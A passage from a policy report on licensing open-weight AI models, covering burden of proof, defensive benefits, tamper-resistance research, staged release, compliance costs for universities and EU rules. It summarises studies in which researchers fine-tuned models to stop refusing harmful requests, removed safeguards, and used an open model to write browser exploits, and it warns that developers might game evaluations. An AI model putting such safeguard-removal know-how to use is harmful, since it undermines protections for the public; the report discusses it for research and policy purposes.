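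AI Frontiers would put the burden of proof on the authority, which would need evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence before imposing restrictions. It cites the 2025 safety report, which found the real-world effect of AI on efforts to make pandemic pathogens unclear. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) would put the burden on the developer, who should publish weights only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable. It argues that the absence of a catastrophe so far is no evidence of safety. Discussing the same safety report, it describes a broad consensus that future models will help people of average expertise to create pathogens and mount cyberattacks. The two accounts of the risk are compatible, since one concerns the models of 2025 and the other concerns later models, but the rules they propose have opposite effects. When nobody can measure well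 how much a model adds to a threat, putting the burden on the developer comes close to the prohibition that open-source advocates fear, even if the statute calls it a test.

### Whether defenders gain

Open models also help people defend against attacks, and this benefit should be measured the same way, by how much better defenders do with the release than they would without it. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July 2026 intrusion counts as a benefit by this measure, because a closed model's guardrails had blocked much of the work. Open models have other advantages that a closed service cannot easily match. A hospital or bank can run one on its own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone, and some of the safety research done by AISI's Model Transparency team requires access to weights.

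Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, goes further and argues that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, considers this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

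Evidence from October 2026 favours Papadatos, at least for software that many people use. Programmers often publish the code that repairs a flaw before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the repair to find the flaw. Epoch AI's researchers gave the open model GLM-5.3 such repairs for the Firefox browser. It produced working attacks on six releases, each triggered by a single click, for roughly $1,000 each. A closed model might have managed the same, so the result does not show how much risk openness added. But Kapoor and colleagues' low 2024 estimate for software flaws rested on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. The result weakens that assumption, because users were still exposed after defenders had found the flaw and written the repair.

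How much defenders gain therefore depends on how fast they can act. A security team that patches its own servers the same day may benefit more than its attackers. Someone whose photograph a stranger has altered gains almost nothing from having the same image generator. In biology, preparing a vaccine or a hospital takes far longer than preparing a software update, so giving defenders the same model does less to offset what attackers gain.

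A closed developer could supply part of the defensive benefit by giving vetted security teams a less restricted model. This would have helped Hugging Face if it had been arranged before the attack, but small organisations would depend on a company's decision about who deserves access. The licence conditions in the five federal proposals described above include no method for crediting a model with the attacks it helps to stop. An authority that considered only risks would have counted the break-ins GLM-5.2 might assist and ignored its help in defending a network.

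## Tests and release rules that an open model could pass

Because people can retrain an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests, a regulator has to judge the model as others might modify it. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) defeated the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters. Five of these had extra defences designed to survive tampering. After the attacks, each model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general knowledge test.

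Inventors of such defences often report that these withstand thousands of steps of further training, where a step is one update to the weights. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that outside testers have undone even the best of them within several hundred steps. It concludes that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them expensive.

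A licence that demanded permanent safeguards would therefore ban open models. But a regulator could assume that an attacker has a limited budget, say a few million dollars of computing, and measure how dangerous the model is after the attacker has spent it. Some open models could pass such a test. The assumed budget need not be enormous, because someone who could afford to train an equally capable model from scratch would gain little from a published one.

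### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

A developer might do better by never teaching the model the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. They flagged these documents with a list of keywords and, in one version, used a small classifier to recheck some of them. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

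The researchers then tested the models on weapons-related but fairly harmless biology. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and no better than chance in one format, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training, on about 300 million tokens, meant to teach them the missing material. That was more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood.

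By the 6ND estimate, each of these models took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than a four-thousandth of the 10^26 licensing threshold. The questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training material. The harmless dataset and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous version would require rarer expertise.

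Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing knowledge. When the researchers gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models answered well. An additional safeguard prevented this, but no defence held when the researchers combined supplied text with further training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right text for a model could also read it themselves. That is some reassurance, though an amateur might still need the model to explain the text.

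Later experiments suggest that filtering works better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. When they filtered whole documents instead, the model matched one trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. Both effects grew with model size, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with training that suppresses a subject. The combination damaged the model's general ability less than suppression alone, but these experiments also used medicine and stopped at about 1 billion parameters.

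Evidence from a much larger model is less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict. Halving the data is much milder than removing it, so this result does not refute *Deep Ignorance*. *Open Technical Problems* concludes that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics, or for tendencies such as producing toxic text. Whether it would work for hacking is an open question, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. This gap is serious because hacking is where the 2026 tests found the clearest advances in open models.

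Not all developers have adopted the technique either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, describes filters for personal data and sexual content but postpones filters designed for specific harms until future training.

### Testing the worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI ran the kind of test a regulator might require. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took a nearly final copy of the model and tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They trained it to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its other abilities. They then trained one version to excel at biology and another at hacking. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build a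 comparable model from scratch.

They compared the modified versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, they also compared the modified versions with other open models.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests used by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on three | Level or slightly better on three, clearly better on one |
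| Four biology tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hacking puzzles | Worse | Not tested |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not tested |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. They acknowledged that a real attacker might get more out of the model, because their training data were limited, their tools were simple and they did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also did not give rival open models the same treatment, so they may have underestimated those models and overstated how much gpt-oss added. A regulator would also have reason for caution because OpenAI designed the main tests and decided whether the result was good enough.

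Thinking Machines, an American AI company, did something similar for Inkling, an open-weight model released in July 2026. Four outside organisations tested the model before release, and the company trained versions that complied with harmful requests. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, these versions gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models already gave. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until testing was complete.

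An open model could therefore qualify for a licence based on worst-case testing. But gpt-oss and Inkling passed their developers' tests because they added little to the danger from existing models, not because their safeguards were durable. Thinking Machines says that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier. An open model that was well ahead of the others in a dangerous ability would need a safeguard that survives modification, and nobody has demonstrated one at that scale.

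The test is also expensive. Few applicants could match OpenAI's training methods or spend a million dollars attacking their own model, so a government that wanted smaller developers to apply would have to run the test for them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that one proposal for mandatory evaluation by CAISI would let developers release their models if CAISI missed its deadline. If the agency had too few staff, untested models could therefore be released. Removing the deadline would prevent this, but an understaffed agency could then keep an open model waiting until it was obsolete.

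### Between publishing and refusing

A licensing authority that can only approve or refuse has to make an irreversible decision on uncertain evidence. Several designs give the authority or the developer more choices.

| Design | Who decides | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tiers | Safety institutes set the thresholds; a regulator or the developer applies them | The risks at the model's level of ability are manageable |
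| Staged release | The developer, or a regulator at each stage | Earlier stages revealed no serious problem |
| Access for vetted researchers | The developer or an access committee | Recipients are qualified and can keep the weights secure |
| Fixed delay | Legislators set the period | Equally capable closed models have been available for that long |
| Antitrust safe harbour | Independent evaluators | The model passes a risk evaluation |
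| Liability safe harbour | Legislators or a regulator set the procedures; courts apply them | It followed the procedures |

**Capability tiers.** Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes to set risk thresholds and testing methods, so that developers can publish most models freely and face stricter conditions for the most capable. They argue this partly because companies make inconsistent decisions when left to decide for themselves. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues admit that those benchmarks do not match Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests, so the DeepSeek model may not have been as dangerous.

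The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, sets out release rules that a developer applies to its own models. The developer would publish "green" models, restrict or stage the release of "yellow" ones and suspend the release of "red" ones. An open model crosses a threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer cannot supervise how people use it. Open-source advocates can object that the rules treat open models unequally, and safety advocates can object that a company with models to release is judging itself. The framework also adjusts the threshold to how well society can withstand misuse. This is sensible in principle but hard to apply to published weights, which reach well-prepared and badly prepared countries at the same time.

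Critics of regulation may reject any system of official approval. When some US officials favoured testing modelled on drug approval in 2026, AEI, a free-market think tank, objected that AI models are not drugs. Tiered rules at least avoid treating every model like a new drug. But Özcan and colleagues, who support tiers, concede part of the foreclosure claim. They accept that some models may eventually be too capable for any tier of openness to be safe, "leaving most of the world without access to them".

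**Staged release.** A developer can start with a monitored service for a few users, open it to the public, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Elizabeth Seger and others argued in 2023 that developers should not publish some highly capable models, at least at first. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 before the public and published the weights last. Moonshot planned a much shorter staged release for Kimi K3, with at most eleven days between its two stages.

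The early stages give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses, but they do not make the model less capable. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to produce the Firefox attacks described above. Monitoring also reveals only what people do while they know the developer can watch, and a criminal can wait until the weights are released.

Supporters of open release worry instead that the last stage may never come. Thinking Machines, which favours staging, says that the stages do not automatically end with publication. It has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or how to measure whether society is ready. It also has a commercial interest in one of the intermediate stages, because it runs Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune models without necessarily receiving the weights. A licensing law could reduce this uncertainty by setting a date on which the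 next stage begins unless the regulator finds a specific problem.

For models above a safety threshold but with clear scientific value, Özcan and colleagues would let only credentialed researchers download the weights. They compare this to UK Biobank and the American database dbGaP, which share sensitive genetic and health data with approved scientists. Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, also suggests that some future weights might be available only to verified users.

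This would preserve much of the research that needs weights, including studies of how a model works internally. It would not preserve open release, because start-ups, hobbyists and researchers outside recognised institutions could be left out. The security objection is also strong, as the LLaMA leak showed. Every criminal who copies a leaked frontier model could find it useful, so the harm could spread further than that of a leaked health record, which falls on the people it describes.

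Özcan and colleagues also propose sandboxes, where researchers work with a model but never receive the weights. These are safer but rule out some experiments. Other compromises are still immature. *Open Technical Problems* discusses splitting a model between the user's computer and the developer's, which slows the model down and may let attackers reconstruct the hidden part. Current methods for running a model in encrypted form work only for models with up to tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model has.

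A law could set a fixed delay, allowing a developer to publish an open model only once closed models of equal ability had been available for twelve months. If open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, as most of the 2026 estimates suggest, their developers would have to hold finished models for another four to eight months, whereas a three-month rule would rarely delay a release.

The idea has some support in NTIA's 2024 report, which called the abilities of closed models good indicators of what open models may do later. The agency wanted audits of closed models more capable than the best open ones, to provide early warning. A delay would give officials time to act on such a warning. Developers could also plan around a delay more easily than around an official's judgement of risk.

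But a single waiting period would suit some dangers badly, because a year is a long time for repairing software but a short time for preparing hospitals for a new pathogen. Competitors' decisions could also delay open developers. Anthropic initially kept its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability. If the waiting period started only at public release, a closed company could hold back its open rivals by keeping its own model private. And an open developer that got ahead of every closed company would have to wait for one to catch up before its own waiting period could begin.

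A safe harbour is legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes one for leading AI companies that want to cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. According to Just Security, that law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at rival firms. In exchange for protection, the companies would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

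The plan reverses the usual bargain by giving developers a legal benefit in return for open release, instead of requiring them to get permission for it. Universities would get a steadier supply of American models to study. Safety advocates might worry that a promised schedule would pressure the evaluators to approve. Open-source advocates might reply that the plan leaves closed companies to supply the open models and does nothing for an independent developer that needs a licence. The companies might also turn the offer down because, according to the Manhattan Institute, fear of distillation is one reason they keep even their older models closed.

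A liability safe harbour would help independent developers more directly. Under SB 1047, a developer could not have known in advance whether a jury would consider its precautions reasonable. Legislators could instead specify a procedure, such as worst-case testing by an approved laboratory and publication of the results, and protect developers who follow it from liability for what others do to their models. But developers might then do only what the procedure required and ignore risks it missed. *Open Technical Problems* warns that without common tests for tampering, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. The Institute for Security and Technology favours liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour, because the threat of liability gives developers a reason to meet their other duties. A narrower safe harbour could cover only harm from other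 people's modifications, and exclude any developer that concealed a test result or released a model it knew to be dangerous.

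## How licensing would reach universities, nonprofits and small developers

Worst-case tests and staged releases suit companies with money and staff. Licensing could hurt smaller organisations by requiring them to hold a licence, by imposing costs and delays they cannot absorb, or by stopping companies from publishing the models that academics study. Few universities are likely to need a licence themselves, but a great many depend on models that other developers might need a licence to publish.

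### Academic computing and the thresholds

Most academic AI researchers have very little computing power. In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 of them at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). A typical respondent could use between one and eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, for days at a time. Eighty-five per cent had no budget to rent more from a cloud company. Only 17 per cent reported pre-training models (training them from scratch), and those models had fewer than a billion parameters.

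The respondents were recruited through word of mouth and social media, so they may not be typical. But *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) found a similar result in 5,889 papers accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs. Only about a sixth of papers gave the number, and the reported number was too low in nearly half of the 140 cases the researchers could check. The true median is therefore probably higher, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to bring a typical group near 10^26 FLOP.

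Khandelwal and colleagues also measured training speed. They estimated that four Nvidia A100 chips could reproduce Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI, in 18 days, and that eight newer H100s could do it in four. By the 6ND formula, training that model takes 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. At the same speeds, reaching the thresholds in current laws would take far longer:

| Hardware | Time to 10^23 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
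|---|---|---|---|
| Four A100s | 2.7 years | 270 years | 2,700 years |
| Eight H100s | 7 months | 61 years | 610 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |

The bottom row assumes that the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed. It is plausible, because Khandelwal and colleagues found that Switzerland's universities would soon share 10,000 H100s. A national consortium could therefore reach 10^26 if it used its whole machine to train one model for about ten months, leaving no capacity for other users. The Swiss universities used about 6 per cent of 10^26 for Apertus. A group with only eight good chips could cross a threshold of 10^23 within a year.

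No university is currently close to the frontier. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), Epoch AI counted no notable models from academia in 2024, while industry produced nearly 90 per cent of them. Groups that only fine-tune would also fall outside most licensing designs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) considers fine-tuning that uses more than 15 per cent of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that would cost more than $15 million, which nearly no research centre could afford.

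### A fixed cost and very different budgets

A small developer that did need a licence would have to pay for outside audits, better security and legal advice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a thorough audit, in which outside experts would evaluate the developer's models and practices and check its safety claims against confidential information. The paper focuses on leading companies, and most university groups do not have the security staff or written procedures that such auditors would inspect.

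Reliable estimates of compliance costs are hard to find. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the European Union's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000, or add as much as 17 per cent to development costs. These figures concern the Act's rules for AI in general, not a frontier licence, and they can differ widely. For a project that spends $30 million a year, 17 per cent is about $5 million, more than ten times the other estimate. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable" and instead tries asking chatbots to act as compliance officers.

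The table below therefore uses two invented costs. The lower, $400,000 a year, is near the European figure. The higher, $3 million a year, allows $1.5 million for audits, $1 million for security and $500,000 for lawyers and paperwork. Three of the budgets in the table come from published figures for research spending. The budget for the training run, about $100 million, is an estimate from *Defending Compute Thresholds*, and the remaining two are invented.

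| Who pays | Budget | Share taken by $400,000 | Share taken by $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One university research group (invented) | $1 million a year | 40% | 300% |
| All computing research at a median top-tier university, in states that win little research funding | $6.1 million a year | 7% | 49% |
| The same, in other states | $14.9 million a year | 3% | 20% |
| Ai2's national open-model project | About $30 million a year | 1% | 10% |
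| A single training run of 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | 0.4% | 3% |
| A frontier company (invented) | $10 billion a year | 0.004% | 0.03% |

The university figures come from Allen and Taufer. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is giving the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) $75 million to build open models for scientists, and Nvidia is adding $77 million. GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI lands $152M from Nvidia and NSF* reports that the project lasts five years. Many of Ai2's other grants are probably much smaller. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) describes a climate-modelling grant of about $5 million in cash plus $1.8 million in cloud credits. The higher compliance cost would use up more than half of that cash.

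*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that organisations with more computing resources can handle more scrutiny, so compliance would cost a small fraction of what it takes to develop a frontier model. Under a threshold of 10^26, only developers who spent about $100 million or more on training would have to pay the $3 million. The research group in the table's first row would pay nothing. The cost objection is therefore strong against a licence with a low threshold, such as 10^23, but weak against one confined to frontier models.

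The answer is incomplete, however, because academic projects often receive donated computing time instead of money. A consortium with free use of a public supercomputer might have $100 million worth of machine time and almost no cash for auditors. Ai2's project also receives part of its support as infrastructure rather than money. A legislature could solve this problem at little cost by paying for the audits of any covered model trained on a public machine.

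Delay could be a bigger problem than cost. In a survey by Hao and colleagues, authors reported a median project length of 123 days. A 90-day review, like the one in the Romney bill, would lengthen such a project by almost three-quarters, and doctoral students cannot always wait. Someone would also have to manage the application. Allen and Taufer describe professors who already act as budget planners, project managers and compliance officers, and argue that time is as scarce as money. Universities with large research offices can relieve professors of some of this work, so licensing would probably widen the gap between rich and poor universities as well as the one between universities and companies.

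Small developers can suffer even when no rule applies to them. In August 2026 the White House agreed with a few leading companies on a voluntary review process for frontier models and kept the terms private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the process appears to leave out open-weight models. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Smaller and open-source laboratories feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that the government had reviewed, though some observers thought that having less to comply with would help companies trying to catch up.

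This complaint is plausible, particularly for sales to banks, hospitals and public agencies, whose buyers like official approval. But it is a prediction, and Nolan gives no example of a lost customer. If it proves right, an exemption from licensing could leave small developers worse off than an affordable optional licence would.

### Research on weights that companies publish

Most academics who study large models use models that others built. About three-quarters of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined had a senior author at a university, and only 13 per cent of the papers focused on pre-training. The rest mostly adapted finished models or studied how to run them. Researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama family most often.

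In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reviewed about 550 papers published between 2019 and 2024 whose title or abstract named one of eight families of open models, none of them made by a university. They excluded papers that only prompted a model, which can also be done with a closed one. Of the remaining 258 papers, whose methods needed the weights, nearly 90 per cent had an academic author.

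About 67 per cent of the 258 papers fine-tuned a model, 27 per cent examined a model's internal workings, and 27 per cent compressed a model to run on cheaper hardware. Researchers can do some fine-tuning through a closed developer's service, but with severe limits. The OpenAI service that Miller and colleagues used as their standard accepted a training file of up to 512 megabytes and showed only a few measures of progress. Users could not see what had changed inside the model or try their own training methods. In the 137 closed-model papers that Miller and colleagues reviewed for comparison, researchers did almost nothing except prompt the models.

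The sample shows which kinds of work need weights, but it can't be used to estimate the share of all AI research that needs them, because Miller and colleagues chose prominent models and, for the most popular families, reviewed only the 100 most cited papers. Much of the work that a closed service cannot support is safety research. Researchers in Singapore, for example, found several layers in Llama 2 and Mistral models that were critical to refusing harmful requests, and edited them to resist attempts to get round the refusals. Another group used a model's internal values to design images that controlled its output more than 80 per cent of the time. Outsiders need access to a model's internals to find such weaknesses before criminals do.

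An exemption for universities would protect none of this research if companies stopped publishing weights. How much of it would be lost depends on the threshold. All the models in the sample took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and most had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough for one GPU or a modest cluster. A company that was refused a licence for its largest model could still publish models of that size.

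Few academics could use the largest open models on their own machines anyway. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 1.4 terabytes and need at least 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A group with four GPUs, the median, could not load the model, let alone retrain it. Older weights also remain useful. Miller and colleagues reviewed 100 papers on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and found that 49 needed its weights.

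Losing access to new weights would mainly affect well-equipped groups that study how the most capable models behave, and others who use those models through shared clusters. These groups are fewer than Llama's popularity suggests, but their work may matter most for safety. A method that detects deception in a small model from 2024 may fail on a large one from 2028, and nobody outside the company could test this without the new model's weights.

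Some academics want more than open weights. In *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (Stanford HAI, 2026), James Landay, who directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, argues that people can download and run a model without being able to see how its developer built it or what data it was trained on. He calls this "open distribution" rather than openness. Researchers who want to trace a model's cultural assumptions to its training data, for instance, need the data or a thorough account of it. None of the eight model families that Miller and colleagues studied came with open training data. The filtering experiments described above also required researchers to control the training data from the start.

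Landay wants universities to build and study leading-edge systems themselves, which would make them less dependent on companies but bring them closer to needing a licence. A university consortium that trained a model near the frontier would cross a threshold that almost no academic project approaches today. Ai2, which was still publishing what it describes as fully open models and tools in late November 2026, would also cross it if it trained such a model. People who say that a frontier threshold would not affect universities are assuming that universities will not train models near the frontier.

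### What controls on pathogens did to research

American biologists have worked under something close to a licensing regime for decades. From 1997, laboratories had to register before they could ship or receive certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, Congress passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that extended the rules to possessing them. Laboratories had to register, secure their samples and accept inspections, and everyone with access had to pass a government background check.

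In 2010 Dias and others published a study of the effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, left out those the rules would not have affected, such as review articles, and compared the totals with research funding. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules do not cover. They also interviewed researchers by telephone. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, summarises the results:

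| Organism | Covered by the rules? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the control organism also became more expensive, so the rules cannot explain the whole increase in cost. Dividing by the control's increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. For anthrax, The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* gave only the fall from 17 papers to 3, which makes the effect look larger than the comparison with the control supports.

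Even the adjusted figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Government funding for anthrax research rose sharply after the letters, and a field that suddenly receives far more money may produce fewer papers per dollar whatever the law requires. Morse adds that the study did not account for the type of research or the rising cost of laboratory animals and high-security experiments. He co-chaired the committee that designed the original controls, so he is not neutral, but his objection is sound. Dias and others acknowledged that their data were weak.

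The field also grew, with markedly more papers each year, more institutions taking part, and new scientists arriving, though many did not stay. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. Most interviewees thought collaboration had increased, but they complained of paperwork and slow sample transfers. In separate surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 per cent of researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades. A later survey found that 93 per cent thought the government should regulate these organisms. Such surveys miss people who had already left the field, and more than one prominent scientist publicly gave up the work rather than comply.

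The registration rules for anthrax laboratories are fairly good evidence that licensing makes research slower and more expensive, but poor evidence that it ends academic research. The field grew under those rules, though probably in large part because of new funding, and nobody has promised universities a similar sum to accompany AI licensing. Access would also differ. A registered laboratory could obtain anthrax, but if a model were refused a licence for open release, a university could meet every requirement and still not get the weights unless the law created a separate route for researchers.

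### Exemptions, public computers and vetted access

A research exemption would keep a licensing law from applying directly to universities. New York's law has one, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists it among the few differences in scope between that law and California's. Legislators give up little by including such an exemption, because hardly any university will use it soon. Extending it to nonprofits would also exempt Ai2 and EleutherAI.

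A research exemption is hard to design because the exempt researchers may want to publish their models' weights. If the exemption covers publication, a company could get around the licensing rules by paying a university to train and release a model. If it covers only training and private study, university researchers could build a frontier model but not share it, and open science depends on sharing. A sensible compromise would exempt training for research but require the usual review before release, with the government paying for the tests.

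Public computing would let universities make more of their own models. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that lends computing and other resources to researchers, supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. That money is for operations rather than chips, and it equals about a third of the price of one training run at 10^26 FLOP. The budget of Ai2's five-year project would pay for one and a half such runs, with nothing left for salaries. Public computing on this scale can support much research on small models, but it cannot replace weights released by companies that spend far more.

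Shared national computing may not reach the people who need it most. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at top-tier universities made up about 71 per cent of the users of America's shared national computers and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

Giving vetted researchers access to closed models is the remedy aimed most directly at the loss of open releases. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) reviewed ten programmes that give researchers access to frontier models or AI computing. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not say how long access would last. In at least eight, the public terms left it unclear whether a researcher could start the intended work without further permission from a university.

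Lavinda also describes being the principal investigator of a university research team that won 25 seats on an AI service. University policy required a review before staff acquired even free AI products. Lavinda asked for permission, received an automatic ticket number, and still had no reply 18 days later. One unanswered request does not establish how common the problem is, but it shows that a university's own rules can hold up research after a company has granted access.

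A larger problem is that these programmes mainly provide accounts, credits and computing time. A free account lets a researcher prompt a closed model, but studying a model's internal workings requires much more than that. Researchers can also lose this access. Landay points out that a Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline, which would have interrupted any study that relied on them, whereas a researcher with a downloaded copy could have continued.

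Closed developers could in principle offer deeper access, letting approved researchers inspect a model's internal values or run their own training methods on the company's machines. Miller and colleagues explain that companies hold back because each extra kind of access exposes more of their intellectual property. A licensing law could make such access a condition of the licence for a closed frontier model. That condition would restore some of the research that refusing open releases would take away, but none of the five federal proposals discussed above expressly includes it.

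## Open models under the rules of the European Union and China

Neither SB 1047 nor any of the five federal proposals took effect, so nobody can test the predictions of how they would affect open developers. But developers who publish weights already work under binding rules in the European Union and China. The EU regulates models directly, while China first regulated the services that companies build on models and in October 2026 proposed export controls that would also apply to some of the models.

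### EU duties for open models

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can perform many kinds of task. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Earlier in 2025, a Commission working paper had suggested a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). EleutherAI's Pythia 12B exceeds that threshold but not the final one.

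Anyone who puts such a model on the European market is its "provider" and must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the first two duties don't apply if the provider uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists a further exemption in Article 54, which otherwise requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

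| Duty | Restricted licence, no systemic risk | Free and open-source, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
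| Risk evaluation and reduction, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

Many open-weight models do not qualify for the exemption in the middle column. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deny the exemption to providers who monetise the model. The guidelines also exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require very large companies to ask for permission. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission's AI Office will use them to enforce the Act.

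The exemption ends entirely if a model poses "systemic risk", which includes large-scale risks to safety or fundamental rights and loss of control over the model. The Act presumes such risk if a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the summary of Article 55 in *GPAI models*, the provider must then test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. It must also keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that an open licence is not sufficient reason to exempt such a model. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable. The Commission can also change the threshold unless the European Parliament or member governments object. California's and New York's legislators kept that power for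 themselves.

An open developer can meet most of the systemic-risk duties. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help providers comply, requires signatories to secure a model's weights only until they publish them, a limit the Romney bill lacked. They can also meet the code's requirement to give outside evaluators access by posting the weights for download. Reducing the risk is harder, for the reasons that apply to any licence condition about safeguards. Signatories must not release a model whose remaining risk they consider unacceptable, so an open developer might have to keep a model with a dangerous ability private. But the provider makes that judgement first, and officials then review it.

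### Researchers and people who modify models

The AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) treats these exemptions as separate from the one for open-source models. A European university could therefore train a model of any size and study it privately.

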